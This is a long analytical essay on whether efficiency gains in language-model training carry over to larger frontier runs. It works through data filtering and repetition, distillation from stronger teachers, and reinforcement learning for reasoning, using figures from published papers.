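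Only one of the four savings in Byrnes's rough breakdown, the 6x from cheaper hardware, is almost certain to apply to a larger run. The 2.5x from fuller use of the hardware comes from engineering tailored to a particular combination of chips, software and model size. Byrnes guesses that such work could make a hasty first version 20 times as efficient, and that a further 3x might still be available many months later. But the gains stop at 100% of a chip's capacity, and developers have to redo much of the work when the setup changes. In one of his examples, a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of problems connecting them, and then gets back to 60%. That recovery makes training 1.5 times as efficient, but each operation costs no less than it did before the expansion.

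The other two factors, 5x from better learning algorithms and 8x from better data, are less certain. The gain from better optimisers, one kind of learning algorithm, depends at larger sizes on how well developers adjust the settings. The data saving comes from replacing GPT-2's training data, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with a carefully selected set of educational pages. That change probably helps a great deal on tests of reasoning and knowledge, which are the tests used in this comparison.

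If all four savings applied equally to a more capable model, its cost would also have fallen 600-fold. If only the hardware and learning-algorithm savings applied, its cost would have fallen 30-fold. If the learning-algorithm saving also shrank from 5x to 2x, its cost would have fallen 12-fold.

### Can small experiments advance the frontier?

Researchers disagree about what these failures imply for frontier progress. Some argue that improving a frontier model has become a different kind of work from improving a small one. Because ideas so often fail to carry over, they think no number of cheap experiments can replace experiments near the frontier.

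Critics reply that a strong version of this view would imply that nothing discovered so far will help a system trained with 10 or 100 times as much compute as today's. They point out that developers still use old advances such as the Transformer and mixture of experts. Defenders of the view accept that old gains accumulate but argue that each new one takes more resources to find. Some economic models of research include a similar effect, called fishing out, in which ideas become harder to find as the stock of discoveries grows.

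Useful methods can keep working through huge increases in scale, as the critics say. The Transformer is one example, but its success is weak evidence that a new idea will carry over. Developers dropped the ideas that didn't work, so the methods still in use don't show how often ideas fail to carry over.

The more practical disagreement is how much compute it takes to find the next improvement. Magnusson and colleagues needed about 820,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s to compare 25 collections of text, which would cost around $2.5 million at nanochat's price per chip-hour. Making every model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text would raise that to roughly $250 million, and the largest would still have only 10 billion parameters.

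Developers can avoid most of this expense by screening ideas on small models and testing only the best at larger sizes. When small runs get cheaper, developers can screen more ideas for the same money. The cost of the final tests falls by the same proportion only if the savings also apply to large runs. If they don't, the cost of those tests could still limit frontier progress, even while older capability levels quickly become cheaper to reach.

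## Does better training data help large runs as much as small ones?

In a rough breakdown of nanochat, Byrnes attributed an 8x saving to better data. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han measured something similar in a September 2026 article for the Dwarkesh Podcast.

They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the network design, the optimiser and settings such as the learning rate. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of text much like GPT-2's training data, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

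Patel and Han compared models using OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice, because loss can't be compared fairly between models trained on different text. At 10^19 FLOP, they found a 12.0x gain from six years of better data and a 3.7x gain from better recipes.

Those two gains multiply to 44x, but the measured gain from changing both was 1.57x a year, or about 15x in total. If the new data alone gives 12x, the new recipe multiplies that by only about 1.25. Patel and Han still describe the effects of data and recipe as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. But the effects can add in scores even if the compute savings don't multiply.

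Some rankings depended on the compute budget. The recipe for GPT-NeoX, an open model, did better than GPT-2's at every budget up to 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP but did worse at 10^19. Patel and Han attribute this reversal to noise in the tests. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than OpenWebText, but Patel and Han expect it to do better in larger runs, simply because OpenWebText is so small.

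The size of a dataset hardly mattered in these experiments. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 10^23 FLOP needs about 580 billion, so it would have to go through OpenWebText more than 60 times. The gain over 2019 data could therefore be well above 12x at that scale. But as with the switch to the Transformer, developers who train on text from the whole web already have this benefit.

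Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may help less in large runs, because a large model may have room for almost any text, while a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. They also suspect that better training recipes help large runs more than small ones, since many design changes exist to keep large runs stable.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

A year earlier, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) had proposed almost the same experiment in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* and bet that most of the gains would come from the datasets. Forecasters usually attribute any gains that compute can't explain to better algorithms. Millidge thinks much of this improvement comes from data, and Anson Ho accepts in Epoch AI's newsletter that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer.

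Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which he says has practically the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people test. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure material that people don't test, such as forum posts from 2008. He concedes that he offers no detailed evidence, and Patel and Han's result supports him only for small runs on filtered web text. They didn't test the synthetic and expert-written material he considers important.

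If he is right, much of the saving at an existing capability level comes from having suitable examples for it. A harder skill needs new examples, which somebody has to produce. Millidge points to Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labelling companies with revenues of around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI developers as far as he can tell. The compute needed for old skills can fall steeply while the cost of new ones shifts to producing data, which isn't measured in FLOP. The effort of producing this data has made him expect advanced AI somewhat later.

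Critics reply that companies can repeat the process for every skill worth paying for, and that AI systems will do a growing share of the work. Models also generalise to some tasks their developers never trained them on. But repeating the process means paying for new savings, which is different from the old ones carrying over.

### Running out of good text

Filtering saves compute because the developer no longer trains on useless text. If half of a dataset is useless, removing it cuts the compute needed by about half in a run of any size, provided enough text remains. A stricter filter leaves less text, so a large enough run has to train on it repeatedly.

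Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what this repetition costs. The first few passes cost very little. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that saw 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion tokens once. For longer runs, they fitted a formula for the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much as the repeated ones:

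D′ = U + 15U · (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. D′ never exceeds 16U, however often a developer repeats the text.

Suppose a developer has 2 trillion tokens of web text, a strict filter keeps the best 100 billion, and each filtered token is worth 1.5 unfiltered ones. The table compares two training budgets, both with 20 tokens per parameter.

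| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Model size (parameters) | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens processed | 200 billion | 2 trillion |
| Passes through the filtered text | 2 | 20 |
| Equivalent in fresh filtered tokens | 197 billion | 1.18 trillion |
| Equivalent in unfiltered tokens | 295 billion | 1.77 trillion |
| Fresh unfiltered tokens available instead | 200 billion | 2 trillion |

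The filter makes the training text worth almost 50% more in the smaller run, but in the larger run it makes the text worth less than it would be unfiltered, so the sensible response is to loosen the filter. Muennighoff and colleagues also discount parameters beyond what is useful with a small dataset, which would make the strict filter even worse for the larger run.

Repetition looks less useful in newer measurements. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text, using models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. But at 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell, on average, to half the value of fresh ones after about five passes, compared with about 25 under the 2023 formula. Some heavily repeated runs did worse than a single pass over the same text, which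 is impossible under that formula.

They also found that the extra loss caused by repetition is almost proportional to

z = (R_total − 1) · N/U

where R_total is the total number of passes and N the number of parameters. If the model becomes ten times larger while the text and the number of passes stay the same, the penalty grows about twelvefold. In separate runs on a fixed dataset, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed.

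A fixed dataset can limit how much a model improves with more compute. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict that loss is lowest with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. Beyond that, they predict that more compute makes the model worse, whether it goes to more parameters or more passes. This prediction applies to one training recipe, and a different recipe can make repetition less harmful.

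In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) improved training on repeated data by increasing weight decay. They trained a model with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens, using ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset. Doubling the weight decay raised its average score on 22 tasks from 0.489 to 0.523, compared with 0.550 for fresh text of the same quality. With this adjustment, ten passes over the filtered set gave better results than one pass over a less strictly filtered set ten times its size, across several compute budgets. They still expect the larger set to give better results once data is much scarcer than compute.

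How soon this happens depends on the filter. The full version of DCLM-Baseline, the strictly filtered set they used, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. Production models typically train on 15 trillion tokens or more, and reaching 15 trillion would take about four passes through that set. Keeping only the top tenth of Nemotron-CC, another public web collection, leaves 630 billion tokens, which would require about 24 passes.

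### When larger runs prefer looser filters

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) gave the clearest early demonstration that filtering data can help small training runs but hurt large ones. It compared models that match images with captions, trained either on 128 million image-caption pairs or on the 10% that a popular filter kept. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5%. Beyond 450 million, by which point the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, training on the unfiltered collection worked better.

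Repetition only partly explains why strict filters lose their advantage in larger runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces BETR, which ranks web pages by how closely they resemble example benchmark questions. With no repeated text, the best share of pages to keep rose from the top 3% at 10^20 FLOP to the top 30% at 10^23. Larger models seem to benefit from variety that smaller ones can't use.

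The fitted rule for this trend is

F = 4 × 10^(−5) · C^0.25

where F is the percentage of text to keep and C the training compute. Taken literally, it would have developers keep everything by about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice GPT-4's training compute. But the models behind it used thousands of times less, and the trend was much weaker when model size stayed fixed and only the amount of training text increased.

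In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on 670 million tokens of raw text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. After enough passes over the data, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better on the raw text than on four of the five filtered sets. Larger models also benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

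Their result concerns the best performance attainable with any amount of compute, so it doesn't mean that filtering is already a waste of effort. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text overtakes a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP, around 2,000 times the largest known training run. That estimate extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. It is consistent with the BETR rule, because Nemotron-CC's creators had already cleaned their collection. Removing the worst web text may save compute for several more generations of models, but selecting only a small, high-quality portion stops helping much sooner. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) similarly concludes that filtering is useful mainly for removing bad text at scale, since small high-quality sets lack diversity.

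### Could better data make scaling steeper?

If better data increased the exponent of the scaling law, the benefit would grow with compute and could outweigh these losses. Goyal and colleagues report what looks like direct evidence of this. For the best tenth of their data, error fell as the 0.18 power of the number of examples, compared with the 0.10 power for the worst group they tested. Halving the reducible error would take about 47 times as many examples from the best tenth, or about 1,000 times as many from the worst group, if the supply of fresh examples were unlimited.

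However, their method can't distinguish a steeper curve from one that only starts lower. They gave every group the same coefficient a and let only the exponent and the effect of repetition differ, so any constant advantage of better data would also appear as a larger exponent. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) instead treats poor quality as a reduction in the effective amount of data. This approach predicted loss well in experiments with deliberately corrupted text, and it doesn't require the exponent to change with quality.

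The BETR experiments also point to a fairly constant gain. On one web collection, keeping the top 10% of pages by BETR's ranking instead of the standard DCLM filter's reduced the compute needed by about 1.8x between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. BETR was still ahead at 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The dataset rankings in Magnusson and colleagues' *DataDecide* mostly held in larger runs too. For language models, then, there is good evidence that some of the savings from better data persist when compute increases a thousandfold, but little evidence that they grow.

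A larger supply of good text would help the gains from better data last as training runs grow. Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion come from existing pages that a language model rephrased, with the best pages rewritten in five styles. Models with 7 billion parameters averaged 64.9 on ten tests after training on this collection, and 63.3 after training on an older one with no rewritten text. The two collections were also cleaned and deduplicated differently, so the rewriting may not explain the difference in scores. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code could double the effective amount of training data, even for tasks in ordinary language.

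Nobody has shown that rewriting can keep pace with training runs that grow severalfold each year. Rewritten pages contain much of the same information as the originals, and the rewriting model may also be a limit. Patel and Han consider this a crucial open question because most of the datasets they compared are selections from the same Common Crawl archive.

### Data for one test or for many

A dataset can also save compute on one benchmark without making a model more capable in general. The BETR paper compared the DCLM filter with two datasets, one selected for ten standard tests and one for 39 others.

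| How the training text was selected | Average on the 10 standard tests | Average on the 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| To suit the 10 standard tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To suit the 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Selecting training data for the ten standard tests improved scores on them but made the model worse than the DCLM baseline on the other 39. Whether the data saves compute therefore depends on which tests are used to measure performance. The effect is stronger when data is selected for a single test. Models trained on text selected for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scored 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. Models trained on text selected for MMLU scored 53.0%.

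Even when selection covered all ten tests, the gain over unfiltered text ranged from 1.8x on WinoGrande, a test of language understanding, to 10.4x on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Patel and Han's 12x figure is likewise an average over easy tests, and they expect very different numbers for coding or problem-solving.

As the researchers selected training data for more of the 39 tests, from five upwards, scores kept improving on the ten standard tests, which were never used in the selection. This is evidence that better data can improve general ability, but the ten tests differed from the ones used for selection but were not harder, and a developer pursuing a new capability may have no example questions to guide the selection.

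## Do savings from copying a stronger model carry upward?

Developers can also get training data from another AI model. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a more capable one (the teacher). This can make an existing capability level much cheaper to reach, but a developer trying to reach a new level may not have a teacher.

The original form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a training text contains the words "She poured the coffee into a" and continues with "cup". In ordinary training, the model learns to give "cup" a higher probability, and the text provides no information about other words that would have fitted. A teacher might give "cup" 60%, "mug" 30% and "bowl" 2%. A student that learns to match these numbers finds out from a single example that "mug" would also have been a good choice. In symbols, ordinary training minimises −log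 q(cup), where q is the student's probability, and distillation minimises

−Σ p(w) · log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the token w and the sum covers every token the models know.

Developers can also have the teacher write text, such as worked solutions to problems, and train the student on it as they would on human writing. This works even if they can't see the teacher's probabilities.

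DistilBERT, a 2019 copy of Google's language model BERT, was an early success. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

### Distilling a reasoning model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek distilled R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company trained six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The table compares five of these models with R1 and with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, MATH-500 contains easier mathematics problems, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

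| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

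The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, but only 36% on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench. The 32-billion-parameter student kept at least 86% on all four tests. So with the same teacher and examples, a very small student is enough for the easier level, but the harder levels need a much larger one.

The number of examples matters more on hard tests too. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's students with Qwen models trained on s1K, a small set of carefully chosen solutions. At 32 billion parameters, the s1K model matched DeepSeek's student on GPQA, at 60%, and came close on MATH, with 87% compared with 91%. On AIME it scored 37% compared with 83%. GPQA scores alone would not have shown the benefit of more examples. The exact gap is uncertain because the two models started from different versions of Qwen and AIME has only 30 problems.

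Small students may also lack much of the teacher's knowledge. The 1.5-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but did far worse on GPQA, which requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. Starting from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics probably also raised its mathematics scores.

DeepSeek's comparison of the students covers only reasoning tests, so it provides no direct evidence about rare facts or long tasks, though there are reasons to expect weaknesses in both. A small model has less room to store facts, and 800,000 examples can include only a tiny fraction of the facts stored in R1. Most of the examples are also a single question and answer, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this may limit even R1 in longer conversations.

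### The ceiling argument

Ho argues that the usual calculation of effective compute doesn't work for distillation. Suppose that nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Distillation can produce a model almost as good as the best existing one with much less compute, but it doesn't give developers a way to get a better model out of 10^25 FLOP. If they multiplied that budget by DistilBERT's 33-fold gain, they would get an effective compute of 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but no model trained with that much compute exists for them to copy.

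The saving therefore seems to stop at the teacher's level. An experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* illustrates how much a student depends on a good teacher. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and learns from whether its answers are right. It learned from over five million of its own attempts (more than 10,000 steps, with 512 answers per step) and reached 47.0% on AIME. The distilled model of the same size reached 72.6%.

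DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A better reinforcement learning method might have narrowed the gap in this experiment, but DeepSeek still had to train R1 before other models could learn from its answers.

### Counting the teacher's compute

DistilBERT's 33-fold saving in compute leaves out the training of BERT, its teacher. If training BERT took 1 unit of compute, training DistilBERT took another 0.03, so producing both took slightly more compute than producing BERT alone. If BERT's compute were divided among ten such students, each would account for 0.13 units, and the saving would be about eightfold.

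Some published figures leave out even more. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) calculate that distilling R1 into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model takes over 2,000 times less compute than training an ordinary Qwen model of that size. They count the compute R1 used to write the examples and the compute used to train the student on them, but not the compute already used to pretrain the student. With pretraining included, the distilled model would have taken slightly more compute than the ordinary one.

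They also assume that each example contains 750 tokens, but DeepSeek reports an average of 5,355. The table below uses DeepSeek's figure to recalculate the compute needed to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, assuming three passes through the examples. As a rough substitute for R1's training compute, it uses the estimate for DeepSeek's later V3.2-Exp, 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Costs included | Total (FLOP) |
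|---|---|
| Training the student on R1's answers | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| The above, plus R1 writing the answers | 6.5 × 10^21 |
| The above, plus the student's original pretraining | 7.6 × 10^23 |
| The above, plus a sixth of R1's training | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| The same, but with all of R1's training | 4.6 × 10^24 |

The compute figure for writing the answers is approximate. The formula overstates it by assuming that R1, a mixture-of-experts model, uses all its parameters for every token, but it also leaves out the answers that DeepSeek discarded. These errors hardly affect the last three rows.

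The same student thus takes between 6 × 10^20 and 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a more than 7,000-fold difference, depending on what is counted. The lowest figure applies to a developer who can download both the Llama model and a set of R1's answers. The highest is closer to the compute needed to reach this level by this route for the first time. Dividing R1's training compute among six students is reasonable if DeepSeek trained R1 only to produce them, but R1 was also a product, so the students' fair share may be smaller.

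None of these totals gives the compute-equivalent gain. The student scored 50.4% on AIME, while Wani and colleagues measured 10% for the ordinary Llama model. Calculating the gain requires knowing how much compute a Llama model would need to reach 50.4% without a teacher, and no one has run that experiment.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

The evidence is better for distillation during pretraining. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, with the students learning to match the teacher's probabilities. They fitted a formula that predicted the students' loss to within about 1%.

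Even when the teacher's cost was not counted, distillation helped only up to a point. With enough text and compute, ordinary training did at least as well for a model of the same size, because the model learned directly from the text and wasn't limited by an imperfect teacher. Larger students needed more compute to reach that point, so a small model may stop benefiting from a teacher at a compute budget where a larger one still gains.

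Developers who have to train a teacher for a single student are better off without distillation, because ordinary training always gave a lower loss for the same total compute. Training a teacher can be worthwhile if it has other uses or trains several students, but running it also takes a lot of compute. For every token the student trains on, running the teacher takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training the student. A teacher more than three times the student's size therefore takes more compute to run than the student takes to train, unless the developer can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them.

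A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. As Busbridge and colleagues improved the teacher, the student improved at first and then got worse. They call this the capacity gap and attribute it to a difference in the two models' ability to learn, not just in their sizes. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

The larger the student, the lower the loss of its best teacher. Developers therefore need stronger teachers to keep the benefit as they scale up the student, and at the frontier they eventually run out. This supports the ceiling argument, although the experiments measured pretraining loss and the results may not apply to students that learn from a reasoning model's worked solutions.

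### Ways around the ceiling

A developer can train a large teacher, keep it private and release only the student. The released model may then set a new record with a modest training run, but the teacher had to be trained first. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If such cases are common, the compute estimates for released models understate the compute needed to reach each new level.

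A model can also improve by learning from a selection of its own answers. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 answer each question several times, kept only the correct answers and used them, along with other examples, to train the next version. That version solved 33.2% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, up from 30.4%, but did no better on the medium ones.

This works because a model's best answers are better than its typical ones. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME with one attempt per problem, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of many answers to each problem. Training a student on the more reliable answers could teach it to give them directly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes mentions a similar technique, which trains a model to match, with less thinking time, answers produced with more.

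A student can therefore exceed its teacher's usual score. But this takes extra compute to generate many answers and select from them, and it requires a way to check which are correct. Checking is easier in mathematics than in open-ended work. R1 solved 90% of the AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts. It produced no correct answers to the other 10%, so a student could improve on those only by generalising from other problems.

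A student model sometimes outperforms its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues saw this in some runs where the student was larger than the teacher. The teacher's level is therefore not a strict ceiling, but exceeding it doesn't necessarily raise the frontier, since ordinary training of the same student eventually does as well or better.

R1's students can also beat its single-answer score if they get more attempts. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 83.3% on AIME when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers, compared with 79.8% for a single answer from R1. But this gap is only about one problem out of 30, and R1 still did better when both models had many attempts.

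Another option is to continue training the student by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step but expected it to help substantially. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several attempts to improve the 1.5-billion-parameter student this way and found that most brought no meaningful gain. Two improved its score on AIME 2024, but the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which suggests overfitting to the older test. Only one, DeepScaleR, gave robust improvements across the tests. So a distilled model can improve beyond what it learned from its teacher, but the extra training costs money and may not work.

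### Should estimates of progress include distilled models?

The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models because the study was meant to measure how capability depends on compute in frontier models. A distilled model's recorded training compute usually leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, so including distilled models can wrongly attribute savings to better methods when they came from the teacher's training.

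Scher sees no good reason to exclude distilled models when the question is how quickly others catch up. Developers already use existing models to write training data and help with research, and he expects them to keep doing so. A capability that becomes cheap because a stronger model already exists is still cheap. He also points out that developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, which makes it hard to know which models to exclude.

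The choice made little difference to the study's results. Ho also notes that some studies find very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models, so he isn't convinced that distillation explains it. But if undisclosed distillation is common, some distilled models may have remained in the data.

Scher's approach makes sense for predicting when a smaller developer could match today's best model. An estimate for the first model at the next level must either exclude the saving from copying or include the teacher's compute. Suppose the compute needed for an existing level fell tenfold in a year, and distillation from stronger models accounted for a factor of three. A developer with no stronger model to copy would then see a reduction of at most about 3.3x, though that limit might be a little higher because weaker models can still supply some useful data for stronger ones.

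How quickly others catch up also depends on whether they can train on the best models' outputs. If the developers of those models prevented this, the cost of existing capabilities would fall more slowly, even if the cost of reaching the next level stayed the same.

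## Do gains from reasoning training and longer thinking extend to harder tasks?

Reinforcement learning has a better chance than distillation of improving on the best existing models, because it doesn't need a stronger model to copy, only problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek trained R1 this way using GRPO, a method in which the model attempts each problem several times and each attempt's score is compared with the group's average. If four of 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns one point, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the four right attempts more likely, each with a weight of 0.75, and the other 12 less likely, each with a weight of 0.25.

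Reinforcement learning for reasoning models took little compute at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts it at 3.75% of pretraining compute for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. The paper also notes that OpenAI used over ten times more reinforcement learning compute for o3 than for o1, its first reasoning model. Few developers publish such figures, and Epoch AI thinks there is too little public data to work out a trend.

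Models trained to reason also write much more before they answer, which takes compute that training totals don't include. Suppose a reasoning model with 100 billion parameters matches an ordinary model that took ten times as much compute to pretrain. If both were pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ordinary model would have about 316 billion parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the ordinary model answers in 500 tokens and the reasoning model needs 7,500, the reasoning model uses nearly five times as much compute per answer. It saves about 10^25 FLOP in training, but the extra tokens use up that saving after about nine billion answers, a total that a popular chatbot might reach but a research group would not.

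### Which benchmarks gained

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterparts. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models and found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score. For o1 at high effort, the gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, was equivalent to about 9x the pretraining compute. Across GPQA Diamond and two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and Mock AIME, the central estimate was about 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than the ordinary ones.

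Epoch AI found similar results when it compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, Epoch AI could also separate the gain from training from the gain from longer thinking. The two were about equal, so a 10x gain would be roughly 3.2x from each. Developers pay for the training once, but they pay for the thinking with every answer, and extended thinking made Claude's output 10 to 20 times as long.

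Reasoning models did little better than ordinary ones at guessing where a photograph was taken (GeoBench) or writing fiction (Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark). About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no gain, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Mathematics is easier to check than fiction, which probably explains part of the difference. But reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers, so it's hard to predict which tests will show gains.

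These results don't show whether the gain increases with difficulty. The GPT models gained more on Mock AIME, which is harder than MATH level 5, but the Claude models gained more on MATH level 5. The estimates also rest on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Where the gain is very large, an ordinary model that performs as well as the reasoning model may be impossible to train, because there isn't enough text.

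### Faster recipes and higher ceilings

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of doing reinforcement learning, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They tested individual changes in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, compared complete recipes at 16,000, and trained their preferred recipe, ScaleRL, for 100,000. They measured the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. Their curve for the pass rate R after compute C is

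R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches but never exceeds. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. One training recipe can therefore be better than another because it improves faster or because it has a higher ceiling.

Some changes raise the ceiling but also increase the compute needed to approach it. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on response length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645, but C_mid rose from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. The table uses their fitted values and assumes that both runs start at a pass rate of 30%.

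| Pass rate reached | GPU-hours, 14,000-token limit | GPU-hours, 32,000-token limit | Saving from the shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2,500 | 9,800 | 4.0x |
| 55% | 5,300 | 19,000 | 3.5x |
| 60% | 15,000 | 31,000 | 2.1x |
| 63% | never | 58,000 | none |

A developer who compared the two limits at 10,000 GPU-hours would choose the shorter one, and the model would then never reach 63%, however long it trained. Similarly, small batches led early on, but the fitted ceiling was 0.605 for batches of 512 attempts and 0.645 for batches of 2,048. Repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that differed by up to 0.015, so these gaps are probably real but not large.

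Other changes mostly affected speed. When the chips that generate attempts and the chips that train the model worked continuously instead of taking turns, they spent less time idle and the model reached a similar ceiling sooner. This kind of speedup applies at every level below the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing it from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, so its benefit overlapped with those of other changes, much as the benefits of Transformer refinements overlap.

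Khatri and colleagues argue that developers can spot the better recipe early by fitting the curve to the first part of a run. In their longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000. Early fits are a better guide than early scores, but they don't establish where the ceiling is, because a curve with a ceiling and one without can look the same for a long time. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale to two runs, and both fits were nearly perfect. When they extended the runs to almost twice the compute, the run on mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

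Starting with a stronger model raised the performance ceiling more than any of these choices of length or batch size. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, had a fitted ceiling of 0.710 and exceeded the smaller model's performance with one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, not counting pretraining.

### Starting thresholds

Reinforcement learning can also fail to start. If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, each of them equals the group's average, and the model learns nothing from it. When an attempt succeeds with probability p, the share of groups of N attempts with at least one success is

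1 − (1 − p)^N

For groups of 16, that is about 15% if p is 1%, but only 0.16% if p is 0.01%.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a training run needs. They trained small models on puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works, but sometimes the player has to switch to another. They controlled how often the pretraining data showed this switch, and before each run they calculated how many groups would contain a successful one. When they expected about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. Half did when they expected 35, and nine in ten did when they expected 80.

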